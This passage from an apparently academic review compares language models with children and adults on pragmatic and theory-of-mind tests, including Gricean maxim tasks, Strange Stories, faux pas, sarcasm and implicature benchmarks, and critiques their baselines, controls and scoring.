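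The models' scores are also less precise than 2,250 items would suggest. Each maxim has 450 items, but these come from only 25 dialogues, each in 18 versions with different names and reworded questions. If a model treats all the versions of a dialogue alike, the 450 items amount to 25, and the true margin of error is about 4.2 times (the square root of 18) the one calculated from 450. This worst case is plausible, since *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing model scores, cites work in which margins that allowed for repeated items were more than three times the usual ones. In the worst case, OLMo-1B's interval on saying enough runs from 0.57 to 0.89.

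The claim that OLMo-1B beat children on informativeness is therefore weak, as is any claim that the larger BabyLMs equalled them, although both averages are 0.58. The children's advantage on truthfulness and relevance is much better supported, since the children made no mistakes in 80 answers and the BabyLMs got more than a quarter wrong. OLMo-1B's overall deficit of seven points is less certain. Its score of 0.79 is just outside the children's interval of 0.80 to 0.90, which may be too narrow because it treats 200 answers from eight children as independent.

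### Other children, other baselines

The baseline also depends on which children are tested and which items are used. Okanda, Asada and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults*, tested 62 Japanese children aged four to six and 21 adults. They tried 34 items on another group of adults and kept the 30 that worked best, including five that tested avoiding ambiguity, a maxim of Manner. They recorded every answer in a neutral voice, since children can use a speaker's tone as a clue. The four-year-olds did no better than chance on any maxim. The five-year-olds beat chance on four of the six maxims, and the six-year-olds beat it on all six.

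The Japanese six-year-olds averaged 4.05 out of 5 (0.81) on saying enough and 3.20 (0.64) on redundancy. The eight children in the 1996 study showed the opposite pattern, with 0.58 and 0.78. OLMo-1B scores lower than the Japanese children on saying enough and higher on redundancy. Neither comparison is exact because the items and the language differ, but the model's supposed strength in saying enough depends on which children it is compared with.

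Politeness items are also a poor measure of pragmatic competence because a low score may reflect a different view of good manners instead of a failure to understand the conversation. In the Japanese study, adults scored 0.72 on these items, below the six-year-olds' 0.78. Some of the children explained that their teachers had told them not to be rude, while adults said it could be kinder to tell a friend the truth about unsuitable clothes.

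Siegal, Surian and colleagues (2010), in *Bilingualism Accentuates Children's Conversational Understanding*, dropped the five items on saying too little, on which OLMo-1B appeared to beat children, because children might find their context ambiguous. Groups of children differed widely on the remaining 20 items. In Italy, preschoolers who spoke German and Italian averaged 17.6 out of 20, while those who spoke only Italian averaged 14.7. That gap of about 15 percentage points is twice the overall gap between OLMo-1B and the 1996 children. The test's reliability, a measure of how consistently its items rank the same children, was between 0.54 and 0.75, where 1 is the maximum. This is modest for a whole test, and a five-item score for one maxim is likely to be even less reliable.

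Choosing between two answers may also make children look more competent than they are. Panzeri and Foppolo (2021), in *Children’s and Adults’ Sensitivity to Gricean Maxims*, describe an experiment with five-year-olds who had accepted "some" in a judgment task when "all" was true. Most of them still did almost perfectly on the Conversational Violations Test. In their own study, Panzeri and Foppolo therefore presented one answer at a time. In one example, a boy draws a dog and a cat. When a blindfolded puppet asks what he has drawn, he says, "I drew a dog," and the participant awards him a bronze, silver or gold medal.

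Preschoolers gave gold to 47% of answers that said too little, compared with 16% for primary-school children and 3.5% for adults. Many young children who can pick the worse of two answers evidently see little wrong with that answer on its own. Probability scoring has a similar limitation, because it ranks the two answers but doesn't show whether the model would treat the worse one as faulty.

Panzeri and Foppolo also dispute what the redundancy items measure. One original silly answer describes breakfast as "a hard-boiled egg cooked in hot water in a sauce pan". They regard this as long-winded, so it would breach Manner instead of Quantity. People seem to mind long-windedness less than missing information. In Panzeri and Foppolo's study, adults gave gold to 31% of the wordy answers.

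The children and the models also did different tasks, which is a problem in many comparisons of this kind. The children had to judge which answer was odd and, as Okanda and colleagues point out, resist pointing at the puppet whose answer they preferred. The models only had to assign the good answer a higher probability than the odd one.

### A wider set of children's tasks

*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) adapted 19 kinds of task from developmental psychology, mostly on causes, analogies and false beliefs. GPT-5.2 wrote 11 multiple-choice questions for each kind, and Dhole scored two BabyLM versions of GPT-2 by the probability they gave each option. The model trained on 10 million words averaged 52%, and the one trained on 100 million 54%.

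Only a few of the tasks depend on pragmatics. In class-inclusion problems, an adult might show a child five dogs and two cats and ask whether there are more dogs or more animals. Young children often say "more dogs", perhaps because they assume the adult wants to compare dogs with cats. On 11 questions about the effect of such wording, the smaller model answered four correctly (36%) and the larger one three (27%).

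In another task, someone accidentally disturbs a row of objects, and the question is whether the row still has the same number. Psychologists make the disturbance accidental because a deliberate rearrangement may lead a child to think that the adult expects a different answer. The smaller model answered all 11 questions correctly and the larger one only six. This is a bigger difference, but all 11 questions are variants of one original, so it could come from a single quirk of wording. Dhole considers most of the 19 tasks trivial for leading models when presented as text, and recommends the benchmark for diagnosing small ones.

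## Strange Stories and other clinical tests given to chat models

A child can pass the Conversational Violations Test by noticing that a remark is odd. Other tests also require the child to work out why the speaker said it. Clinical researchers built several of these to study autism, and since 2023 other researchers have given them to chat models, which are instruction-tuned models designed for conversation. The best models now answer almost every question correctly on some of these tests. Several early failures seem to have depended on how the researchers worded the question.

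### Happé's Strange Stories

Happé (1994), in *An advanced test of theory of mind*, addressed a problem for the proposal that the main difficulties in autism come from an impaired theory of mind. A minority of autistic people passed first-order tests, and some also passed second-order ones, yet they still struggled socially. The tests may have been too easy. According to *Another advanced test of theory of mind*, second-order tests reach their ceiling at a mental age of about six.

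Happé's stories are closer to everyday life. In most, a character says something that is not literally true, and the participant has to explain why. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) tested children and models on a version with seven stories, in rising order of difficulty: a lie, pretend play, a practical joke, a white lie, a misunderstanding, sarcasm and a double bluff. Other versions add types such as persuasion and figures of speech, which the language model benchmark *CogToM* (2026) treats as separate tasks.

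In the white lie story, a girl hopes for a rabbit for Christmas but gets a pile of books. She says she is really happy with her present. The researcher asks whether this is true, and then why she says it. Answering "no" to the first question earns one point. Two expert raters agree on a score of zero, one or two for the reason, with full marks for explaining that she doesn't want to hurt her parents' feelings. Dividing the total by three gives a score between 0 and 1, so a child who says "no" but can't explain the remark gets 0.33.

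A double bluff is harder because the speaker tells the truth in order to mislead. In one story, soldiers who are certain that a prisoner will lie ask him where his army's tanks are, and he truthfully says they are in the mountains. The story has no true-or-false question. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) gives its marking guide. An answer gets two points if it recognises that the soldiers will disbelieve him and search elsewhere, one if it mentions only his aim, such as saving the tanks, and none if it says "he was scared".

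The marking has to be this specific because people can talk about thoughts and feelings without understanding the situation. In *The Strange Stories Test* (Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen, 1999), autistic adults often mentioned mental states in their explanations but had difficulty finding ones that fitted the context. A low score may also come from trouble with stories in general, so *Revisiting the Strange Stories* (White, Hill and colleagues) added control stories about animals and nature, along with lists of unconnected sentences. Autistic children who had failed other theory of mind tests did worse than the control group on stories about people and animals, but not on the other material.

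Children's scores on the Strange Stories rise throughout the primary-school years. O'Hare, Bremner and colleagues tested 140 typically developing children aged 5 to 12 in *A Clinical Assessment Tool for Advanced Theory of Mind Performance* (2009), and even the youngest earned about a third of the possible points. The stories may not all measure one ability. *What does the Strange Stories test measure* (2023), a study of 256 Pakistani and British children, reports differences between the story types and cites recent doubts about how closely the test relates to other measures of advanced theory of mind.

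### Eleven models and 73 schoolchildren

Van Duijn and colleagues tested four base models and seven instruction-tuned ones in 2023. They also tested 37 children aged seven to eight on the Strange Stories and on two false-belief stories. Another 36 children, aged nine to ten, took only a separate test of memory and nested beliefs, so the study compares the models with only the younger group on the Strange Stories.

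Happé's stories had been in print for almost thirty years, so a model might have memorised them. To check for this, the researchers tested three versions of each story: the original, a light rewrite with new names and objects, and a new scenario that kept only the type of problem, such as irony. If a model relies on memory, its score should fall as the versions differ more from the original.

GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on all seven Strange Stories. Rewriting the stories barely changed the scores of the large instruction-tuned models, but sharply lowered those of two smaller ones, Flan-T5 and the tuned version of Falcon-7B. This is good evidence that the large models could interpret a white lie or a sarcastic remark they had not read before.

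The models' false-belief results were less stable. In the first-order story, Anne moves a ball while Sally is away, and the child says where Sally will look for it. In the second-order story, an ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving his van, and later tells Anne too, without Sally knowing. The child then says where Sally thinks Anne has gone to buy ice cream. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better than the children on the original second-order story, but fell well below them on the wholly new scenario. The children averaged only 0.225 on second-order stories, so the models failed the new one almost completely. But there was only one new scenario, and its wording may have been the cause.

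The seven- and eight-year-old children averaged only 0.45 on the first-order story, although many psychologists expect children to pass first-order tests from about age four. Van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores. The children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, which takes patience as well as skill. They also had to justify each answer, whereas children usually pass such tests by naming the right place.

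The need to justify answers can't fully explain the children's low average. A score of 0.225 is 0.675 points out of three. Even if the children earned all of those points by naming the right place, about a third of them must have named the wrong one. Either reading and typing lowered their scores or they found the second-order story itself hard. In both cases, a model that outscored them had only beaten a low score.

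The test for older children has long stories and true-or-false questions with up to five levels of nested beliefs, such as what Helen thought Sam believed about her. Almost all the models did worse than the children, but GPT-4 did well at every level. The researchers had never published their version of this test, so GPT-4 cannot have memorised it.

A short follow-up from the same group, also called *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2024), describes some surprisingly strong results on heavily obfuscated stories and calls for more scrutiny of the tests. A model that answers correctly when much of the story is hard to make out may be doing so without following the characters' thoughts.

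### Does instruction tuning teach cooperation?

Averaged over all the tests, some of the large instruction-tuned models reached the children's level, but no base model did. Van Duijn and colleagues explain this with Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative. As children grow up, other people reward them for considering the listener and the context. Instruction tuning rewards models for similar behaviour, and may therefore make them better at taking another person's perspective.

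The base models' results fit this proposal only partly. Three of the four did better than children on first-order false beliefs, and all but the smallest did better than children on the hardest Strange Stories. The most useful comparison is between GPT-davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model of the same reported size. The tuned model did better on the Strange Stories but scored unusually low on false beliefs, where the base model had done better than children on first-order stories. If instruction tuning had improved perspective-taking in general, it should have raised scores on both tests.

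The two groups of models also did different tasks, with tuned models answering questions and base models completing sentences such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". Van Duijn and colleagues think the format and length of the prompts may have hidden some of the base models' ability. The format matters, since an earlier study by Michal Kosinski got better false-belief results from text-davinci-003 with sentence completion.

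Tuning may therefore have taught the models to answer questions without much improving their grasp of other people's perspectives. Researchers could test this by comparing the probabilities that a base model and its tuned version assign to the same answers. If the tuned model still did better, there would be much stronger support for the proposal that tuning improves this grasp.

### A sarcasm test that models failed

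*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool* (Yakura, 2023) reports a much less favourable result on a Japanese test of metaphor and sarcasm. The test's developers wanted to distinguish Asperger syndrome from conditions with similar outward behaviour, such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The test has five questions on metaphor and five on sarcasm, each with five possible answers, including "don't know". A participant who guesses will get about one question in five right.

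| | Metaphor (out of 5) | Sarcasm (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0, 12 billion parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 |
| 199 children aged 8 to 10 (average) | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Metaphor scores rose with model size until they matched the children's, but sarcasm scores stayed at chance level. In one story, an old lady walks into an overgrown garden and says, "oh, what a beautiful garden it is!" The participant then chooses what the lady thinks of the garden. No model chose "messy", and both GPT models chose "lovely".

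Five questions is a small sample, but if GPT-4 had interpreted each sarcastic remark correctly as often as the children did (66% of the time), it would have scored one or less only about 5% of the time. Its low score is therefore unlikely to be just bad luck.

Yet GPT-4 did almost perfectly on van Duijn and colleagues' Strange Stories, including the sarcastic one. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. "Is what he says true?" directs attention to the mismatch between the remark and the facts. Yakura's question about the garden gives no such hint, and the answer "lovely" closely matches what the old lady said. GPT-4 may have been able to explain sarcasm when a question drew attention to it, but not to notice it unprompted. Neither study tested this possibility, which would matter in real conversations because people rarely ask whether a remark was sincere.

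Yakura suspects that instruction tuning is part of the problem. Developers use it partly to discourage biased answers, and this might also discourage a model from guessing at someone's subjective opinion. This is almost the reverse of what van Duijn and colleagues propose. But all six models Yakura tested had some form of instruction tuning, so the study offers no evidence about its effect.

### Hints, irony and faux pas

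In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave three chat models a set of tests, repeating each in 15 separate chats. About 50 adults took each test for comparison. In the hinting test, the participant says what a remark means and what the speaker wants the listener to do. In the irony test, the participant says whether the speaker believed the remark.

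| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Better than adults | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

The researchers wrote new items for every test except irony, whose items were not publicly available. GPT-4 did about as well on the new hinting and Strange Stories items as on the published ones, so it probably did not succeed by memorising answers.

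The order is reversed on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing or remembering a relevant fact. For example, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The participant has to say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and what it was, then answer a question about the plot, and finally say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

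Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, gave the faux pas test to 14 models. They followed the original rule that a story counts only if all four answers are right. Children aged 9 to 11 averaged 8.2 stories out of 10 in the original 1999 study, while the best models got four and ChatGPT got three. ChatGPT answered the four questions correctly 60%, 70%, 100% and 70% of the time. Multiplying these gives 29%, so under this strict rule, errors scattered at random across the stories would have been enough to produce its low total.

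The researchers also used ten control stories without a faux pas, and these change the ranking. ChatGPT got nine of them completely right. The two Flan-T5 models that had beaten it got none, because when asked what the offensive remark was, they never answered that there wasn't one.

When ChatGPT could answer freely, it hedged on all 20 stories with phrases such as "difficult to say for sure". Shapira and colleagues think such answers contribute to the ELIZA effect, in which people think a machine understands because its replies sound intelligent. Strachan and colleagues saw similar hedging but interpreted it differently. They scored only the last question, about what the speaker knew. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually answered that the story didn't contain enough information, and only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew.

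This hedging could mean that the models had not inferred what Lisa knew, had no preference between the possibilities, or had a preference but did not commit to it. To find out, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. With this wording, GPT-4 answered every item correctly and GPT-3.5 improved greatly. Shapira and colleagues had told their models to give the most probable answer when in doubt, which may be why ChatGPT did much better on this question in their study than GPT-3.5 did in Strachan and colleagues' original test.

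But the correct answer was still always that the speaker didn't know, so a model could have got full marks by always assuming ignorance. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Amanda meets Michael, a former classmate, at a school reunion. She either complains to him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry, asks where the bar is, or asks, "Do you still write poetry?" Only the last remark suggests that she recognises him. GPT-4's answers changed in the right direction across all three endings. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the last two endings, so its apparent advantage on faux pas probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance.

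These results support the explanation that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker knew but was reluctant to commit to an answer. This reluctance isn't obviously a fault. After the neutral question about the bar, 47% of GPT-4's answers were that it couldn't tell, compared with 9% of people's. The question gives no sign of whether Amanda recognises Michael, so GPT-4's caution seems reasonable. But in the curtains story, most people would see at once that Lisa didn't know, and a friend who said it was unclear would be little help.

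### Results from 2025 and 2026

In early 2024, GPT-4 still scored lower than people (75.3% against 85.4%) on *ToMBench* (2024), a set of eight multiple-choice tasks that includes strange stories and faux pas. Later models have done much better on the individual tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave the 2023 tests to four reasoning models, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. All of them scored perfectly on the first five Strange Stories types. The table gives their remaining Strange Stories scores and their results on second-order false beliefs, where GPT-4 had failed the new scenario.

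| Model | Sarcasm | Double bluff | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude, reasoning on | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The few mistakes are debatable. Claude and Grok-3-mini lost marks on the sarcastic story, in which a boy spills flour all over the kitchen he is cleaning, and his father walks in and exclaims how clean everything is. Both models considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't yet seen the mess. De Haan and colleagues concede that this reading makes some sense, although anyone who pictures the scene will find it hard to believe. The perfect scores also call for some caution, because the newer models may have trained on the 2023 rewrites, which had been online for more than two years.

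De Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 simple theory of mind problems with small changes to the usual plot. Claude earned 10 of the 14 points with reasoning and 7 without. No model earned any points on two problems in which someone moves an object but leaves it in plain view. In one, Lin moves Adu's flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower as soon as he returns, but Claude called the problem a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. Claude seems to have relied on a familiar plot, but people make such mistakes too. When Strachan and colleagues gave similarly altered stories to 757 people, the participants failed half of the variants.

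Babarczy and colleagues altered the stories in two ways. One version removed repeated clues, words that signal cause and effect, and explicit mentions of mental states. Another added irrelevant details, such as the prisoner having concussion. They tested five models and 30 Hungarian university students who spoke fluent English. Removing clues lowered the scores of three small models (Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3) significantly more than the students' scores. GPT-4o's overall scores did not differ significantly from the students'. Neither change significantly lowered GPT-4o's scores, but the irrelevant details lowered the students'.

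GPT-4o and the students also both scored lowest on new stories about invented animals, where they could not draw on what they already knew. They scored about 1.4 to 1.5 out of 2 on these stories, compared with at least 1.84 on stories about mental states. The Strange Stories are now so easy that they cannot distinguish university students from a model at the level of GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5.

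Yakura's sarcasm scores and the poor faux pas results come from models available in 2023, so they are an unreliable guide to current ones. Some newer evidence comes from using a model to mark people's answers. In *Large language models for autism*, Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues (2025) had 21 people answer questions about new stories involving faux pas, irony, hints and white lies, each paired with a control story. GPT-4o's marks did not differ significantly from those of four psychologists. However, its prompt included the scoring criteria, and it could have disagreed with the psychologists about individual answers while giving similar marks overall.

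## A seven-task test with an adult baseline, and the benchmarks that followed

The garbage bag question comes from a test that compares language models with adults. The test covers many of the same phenomena as the children's tasks, but it wasn't designed for children. Sammy Floyd and other researchers wrote the items partly to reveal differences between individual adults, and 374 adults answered them. In late 2022, Hu and colleagues gave seven models nearly identical questions.

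The test has seven parts of 20 to 40 items each. Five parts cover deceits (such as white lies), indirect speech, irony, broken conversational maxims and metaphor. Each item in these parts is a very short story containing a remark, followed by a question about what the speaker meant or why he said it. In the humour part, participants pick the punchline of a joke, and in the coherence part, they decide whether two sentences form a sensible story. The adults were told to answer as quickly as possible, so their scores may understate what people can do with more time.

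### What the wrong answers reveal

Each wrong option in the test represents a different kind of mistake. The table shows the options for the question Nate's wife asks him, "Are you going out?"

| What she is trying to convey | Type of answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| She wants Nate to take the garbage out | Correct | The participant connected the question with the bag |
| She wants to know Nate's plans | Literal | The participant understood the words but went no further |
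| She wants Nate to bring his friends over | Association | The participant relied on ideas that go with "going out" and ignored the situation |
| She wants Nate to spend more time with the family | Word overlap | The participant matched words in the option to words in the story |

The last label describes its option only loosely, since the option shares little with the story except Nate's name. Someone who picks it may well have realised that the wife wants something but guessed wrong about what it is.

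The three smallest models, all with fewer than one billion parameters, did no better than chance. Accuracy rose sharply above that size. The three strongest models beat chance on every task, except for Tk-Instruct (11 billion parameters) on maxims, and came close to adult accuracy on some.

The jump is based on only six models, because OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the seventh, text-davinci-002. Answering by option number is also a task demand that a small model may not be able to meet. Yu and colleagues later ran a different implicature test, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters got 64% right, where chance is 50%.

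Adults who missed the correct answer usually chose the literal one. So did text-davinci-002, though it chose literal answers more often than adults did. Two weaker models favored the literal option over the correct one. These models could evidently interpret the words of the remark but had difficulty inferring meaning beyond them. Given two wrong interpretations of "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts", two of the best models favored the one that investors enjoy picking nuts as much as squirrels do over the one that the company had hired squirrels.

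The models did worst on humour, irony and maxims. Hu and colleagues suggest that understanding all three requires knowing what people normally expect, because the speaker violates those expectations. In one joke, a woman buying a whole pie is asked whether she wants it cut into four pieces or eight. The right punchline is "Four pieces, please; I'm on a diet", which is funny only to someone who knows that cutting a pie doesn't change how much of it there is. Text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline 55% of the time. When it was wrong, it favoured slapstick endings over unfunny ones, so its choices at least partly reflected what a joke needs.

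### Removing the story and scrambling it

A model might get these items right without using the story. To check, Hu and colleagues deleted the stories and kept only the remark, the question and the options. They gave this version to 30 new people and the three best models. They left out the humour and coherence tasks, where deleting the story made no sense.

Accuracy fell most on irony, followed by deceits and maxims, for both people and models, as we would expect if both were using the stories. A father's remark that "it is so pleasant here" is ironic only because his children are fighting in the back of the car. Accuracy fell less on indirect speech and metaphor. Some hints, such as "I am getting cold", are conventional enough to need little context, and the squirrel metaphor depends mainly on knowing about squirrels and investors. A good score on these two tasks is therefore weaker evidence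 that a model can use context.

In a second control, Hu and colleagues gave the same models the stories with their sentences or words in random order, but left the question and options intact. Accuracy remained reasonable on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. One item helps explain why. Dan breaks his mother's vase and tells her, "The dog knocked it over." The correct option, that he doesn't want her to be angry with him for breaking the vase, reveals who broke it, so a model can recover much of the plot without following the order of events. Hu and colleagues did not give the scrambled stories to people, so we don't know how much human accuracy would have dropped.

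### Language statistics or a theory of mind

Hu and colleagues leave open two explanations for the better models' success. The first is that these models have nothing like a theory of mind and rely on patterns in language. For example, stories in which someone says "It's cold in here" may go on to mention somebody closing a window. A model could learn to connect the two without representing what anyone wants. If models can interpret remarks this way, people may sometimes do so too.

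The second explanation is that models develop a rough theory of mind as a by-product of learning to predict text, since so much text describes what people believe and want. Even if they do, they might not need it for this test, because the items were not designed to require reasoning about mental states.

If the second explanation is right, a model should use some of the same internal machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, began by scoring 48 models on 22 theory of mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones. The two averages correlated at 0.68. A model's theory of mind score also predicted its pragmatic score better than its results on two general language tests did. But a generally capable model will tend to do well on both kinds of task, so the researchers also intervened inside 20 of the models:

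1. They recorded the activity of the model's internal units on stories that require theory of mind and on similar stories that don't. In one story, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the model has to say where he will look. In a control story, a printed bus timetable is out of date.
2. They picked out the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total.
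3. They switched those units off and tested the model again.
4. As a comparison, they switched off the same number of units whose activity differed least.

Switching off the theory of mind units lowered pragmatic scores by an estimated 0.30 on the scale of the statistical analysis. Switching off the comparison units lowered them by about 0.23, roughly three quarters as much. If the scale is log-odds, which is usual for this kind of analysis, the difference of 0.07 is less than two percentage points.

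Other results also weaken the case for a shared theory of mind. The drop in performance on pragmatic tasks was not reliably larger than the drop on general language tests. The models that the researchers examined further became worse at keeping track of objects in a text too, so the shared mechanism may partly serve to follow what is happening in a story. Units identified with material about communicative intent should matter most for pragmatics, but they did not have the predicted effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", and it favours the second explanation only slightly.

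### Which stage of training helps

Van Duijn and colleagues proposed that instruction tuning makes models better at taking another person's perspective. Yu and colleagues tested a related idea in May 2025 by comparing 22 models from three stages of training: base models, models tuned on examples of good responses, and models tuned further on preferences between responses.

Many of their items start from scenarios in Hu and colleagues' test. In one, a coworker leaving on a Friday is asked whether she is going to the gym. She might admit that she has been slacking off, or reply, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, and the model has to explain why a speaker would prefer one of them. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10 for their explanations, and models from the third stage generally scored 8 or more.

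GPT-4.1 also compared explanations directly and chose the better one. The table shows how often the model from the later stage won.

| Model | Second stage against base | Third stage against second | Third stage against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61% | 90% | 89% |

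The third stage brought the most consistent gains, while the second made the larger OLMo-2 model slightly worse. But preference training teaches a model to write answers that readers like, and this test grades written answers, so some of the improvement may be in how well the models explain themselves.

The yes/no implicature test avoids this problem because the model doesn't write anything. In an earlier study, the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 scored 58%. Yu and colleagues got 72% from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model and 76% from the 32-billion-parameter one. Newer base models therefore have considerable pragmatic competence before any instruction tuning.

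The amount of training text probably contributes. On the explanation task, a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (6.48 against 6.13). The Qwen3 model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nine times as many as OLMo-2. But the models come from different developers and differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra text.

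### The same questions in 2026

*PILAPS*, published in November 2026, reuses 165 of the original English items, leaving out five jokes whose puns would not work in Chinese. It adds 60 English items based on dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. The table gives accuracy on the three parts that were hardest in 2022.

| | Humour, original | Irony, original | Maxims, original | Humour, sitcom | Irony, sitcom | Maxims, sitcom |
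|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 100% | 97% | 98% | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 80% | 85% | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 65% | 75% | 27% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 51% | 63% | 18% | 35% | 45% |
| Ten native speakers | – | – | – | 66% | 85% | 79% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97% across all seven original tasks, even with its reasoning switched off or minimised. The weaknesses seen in 2022 have almost disappeared in this model, and we can no longer learn much about the strongest models from the original test. Contamination may have raised its score, since the items had been online for years.

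All eight models in the main comparison did worse on the sitcom items, averaged across humour, irony and maxims, but Gemini still beat the native speakers by 87% to 77%. It also beat Chinese speakers on items from a Chinese sitcom, by 90% to 83%. The lead on humour calls for some caution because the correct ending is the punchline from the broadcast script, which may have been in a model's training data. The benchmark uses different character names and shortened scenes to make the source harder to recognise, but it keeps the wording of the dialogue.

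Literal readings remain the most common mistake. They made up 79% of the models' errors on the original English items and 52% on the English sitcom items. Prompts that asked the models to consider the speaker's mental state raised accuracy from 73% to 76% and reduced the share of literal errors on the original items from 79% to 73%. The most successful prompt asked what the speaker thinks or wants "beyond the literal meaning". It may have worked partly by indicating that the literal answer was wrong.

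### Two benchmarks with larger gaps

Two other benchmarks from 2026 report that models are still far behind people. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question the same and changes the situation. For example, a timid house guest who asks "Don't you feel cold?" while the host sits by an open window probably wants the window closed. In another situation, the same question could be a reproach or an offer to turn on the heater. Each wrong option would be a reasonable reading in a different situation, so a model that ignores the situation can't do well. Every item therefore serves the same purpose as the no-story control.

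On 400 difficult items with five options each, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, and people averaged 88%. GPT-4o's score is 62% in the results table but 76% in the paper's introduction.

Arai and Ren's choice of items exaggerates the gap. They kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which favours people. They then selected the difficult ones partly because models and annotators agreed less on them. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

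The errors are more informative than the size of the gap. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models often read hostility into a harmless remark or put too much weight on one detail of the scene, which is almost the opposite of being too literal. The answer options help explain the difference from *PILAPS*, because most wrong answers in *DRInQ* are implied meanings and few are literal.

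*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger gap. Its 300 scenarios contain sarcasm, passive aggression, evasive replies and similar remarks, and the model must choose which of eight emotions the speaker feels. The best of seven models scored 25%, where guessing would give 12.5%. The paper compares this with a human figure of 54%.

The 54% figure is the share of scenarios on which exactly two of the three annotators agreed, not a human score. All three agreed on another 14% and all gave different answers on the remaining 31%, so two annotators chose the same emotion only 32% of the time on average. A model that matches the official answer 25% of the time is not obviously far behind a person trying to match another person's answer.

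The task also measures something narrower than speaker intent. In one item, a programmer accidentally wipes out most of a day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three annotators chose sadness, but a model could recognise the sarcasm and still choose anger. In ten cases, models answered "sarcasm", which is not one of the eight emotions, and the scoring rules converted this to "disgust". Answers in the wrong format also counted as errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13%, but 37% of its answers were in the wrong format, and about 21% of the rest were correct. Models did particularly badly on sarcasm, but for these reasons the result is weak evidence about whether they understood it.

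### Passing without seeing the remark

The no-story control kept the speaker's remark. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) used a control that removed the remark too. Its 271 items include scalar implicatures, implied causes in newspaper articles, and implied meanings in invented and real conversations. For example, a speaker in a recorded phone call says that "some places" charge a certain tax. The model decides whether the interpretation that "Some, but not all, places" do so is true or false. In the control, the model sees only the interpretation and judges it from prior knowledge.

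| | Scalar | Newspaper | Invented conversation | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with the remark | 96% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, without it | 100% | 71% | 88% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with the remark | 100% | 87% | 69% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, without it | 100% | 68% | 83% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with the remark | 48% | 45% | 27% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without it | 100% | 81% | 98% | 82% |
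| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, with the remark | 83% | 84% | 81% | 44% |
| People, with the remark | 100% | 90% | 91% | 78% |

Both of the larger open models in the table got every scalar item right even when the remark was left out. Their perfect or nearly perfect scores with the remark are therefore no evidence that they drew the inference from "some" to "not all". Most things are true of some places but not all, so the implied reading is plausible without the remark. It is also the correct answer to every item, so a model that tends to answer "True" will score well. With its reasoning off, the smallest Qwen 3 model preferred "False" on all 271 items, with and without the remark, and scored zero.

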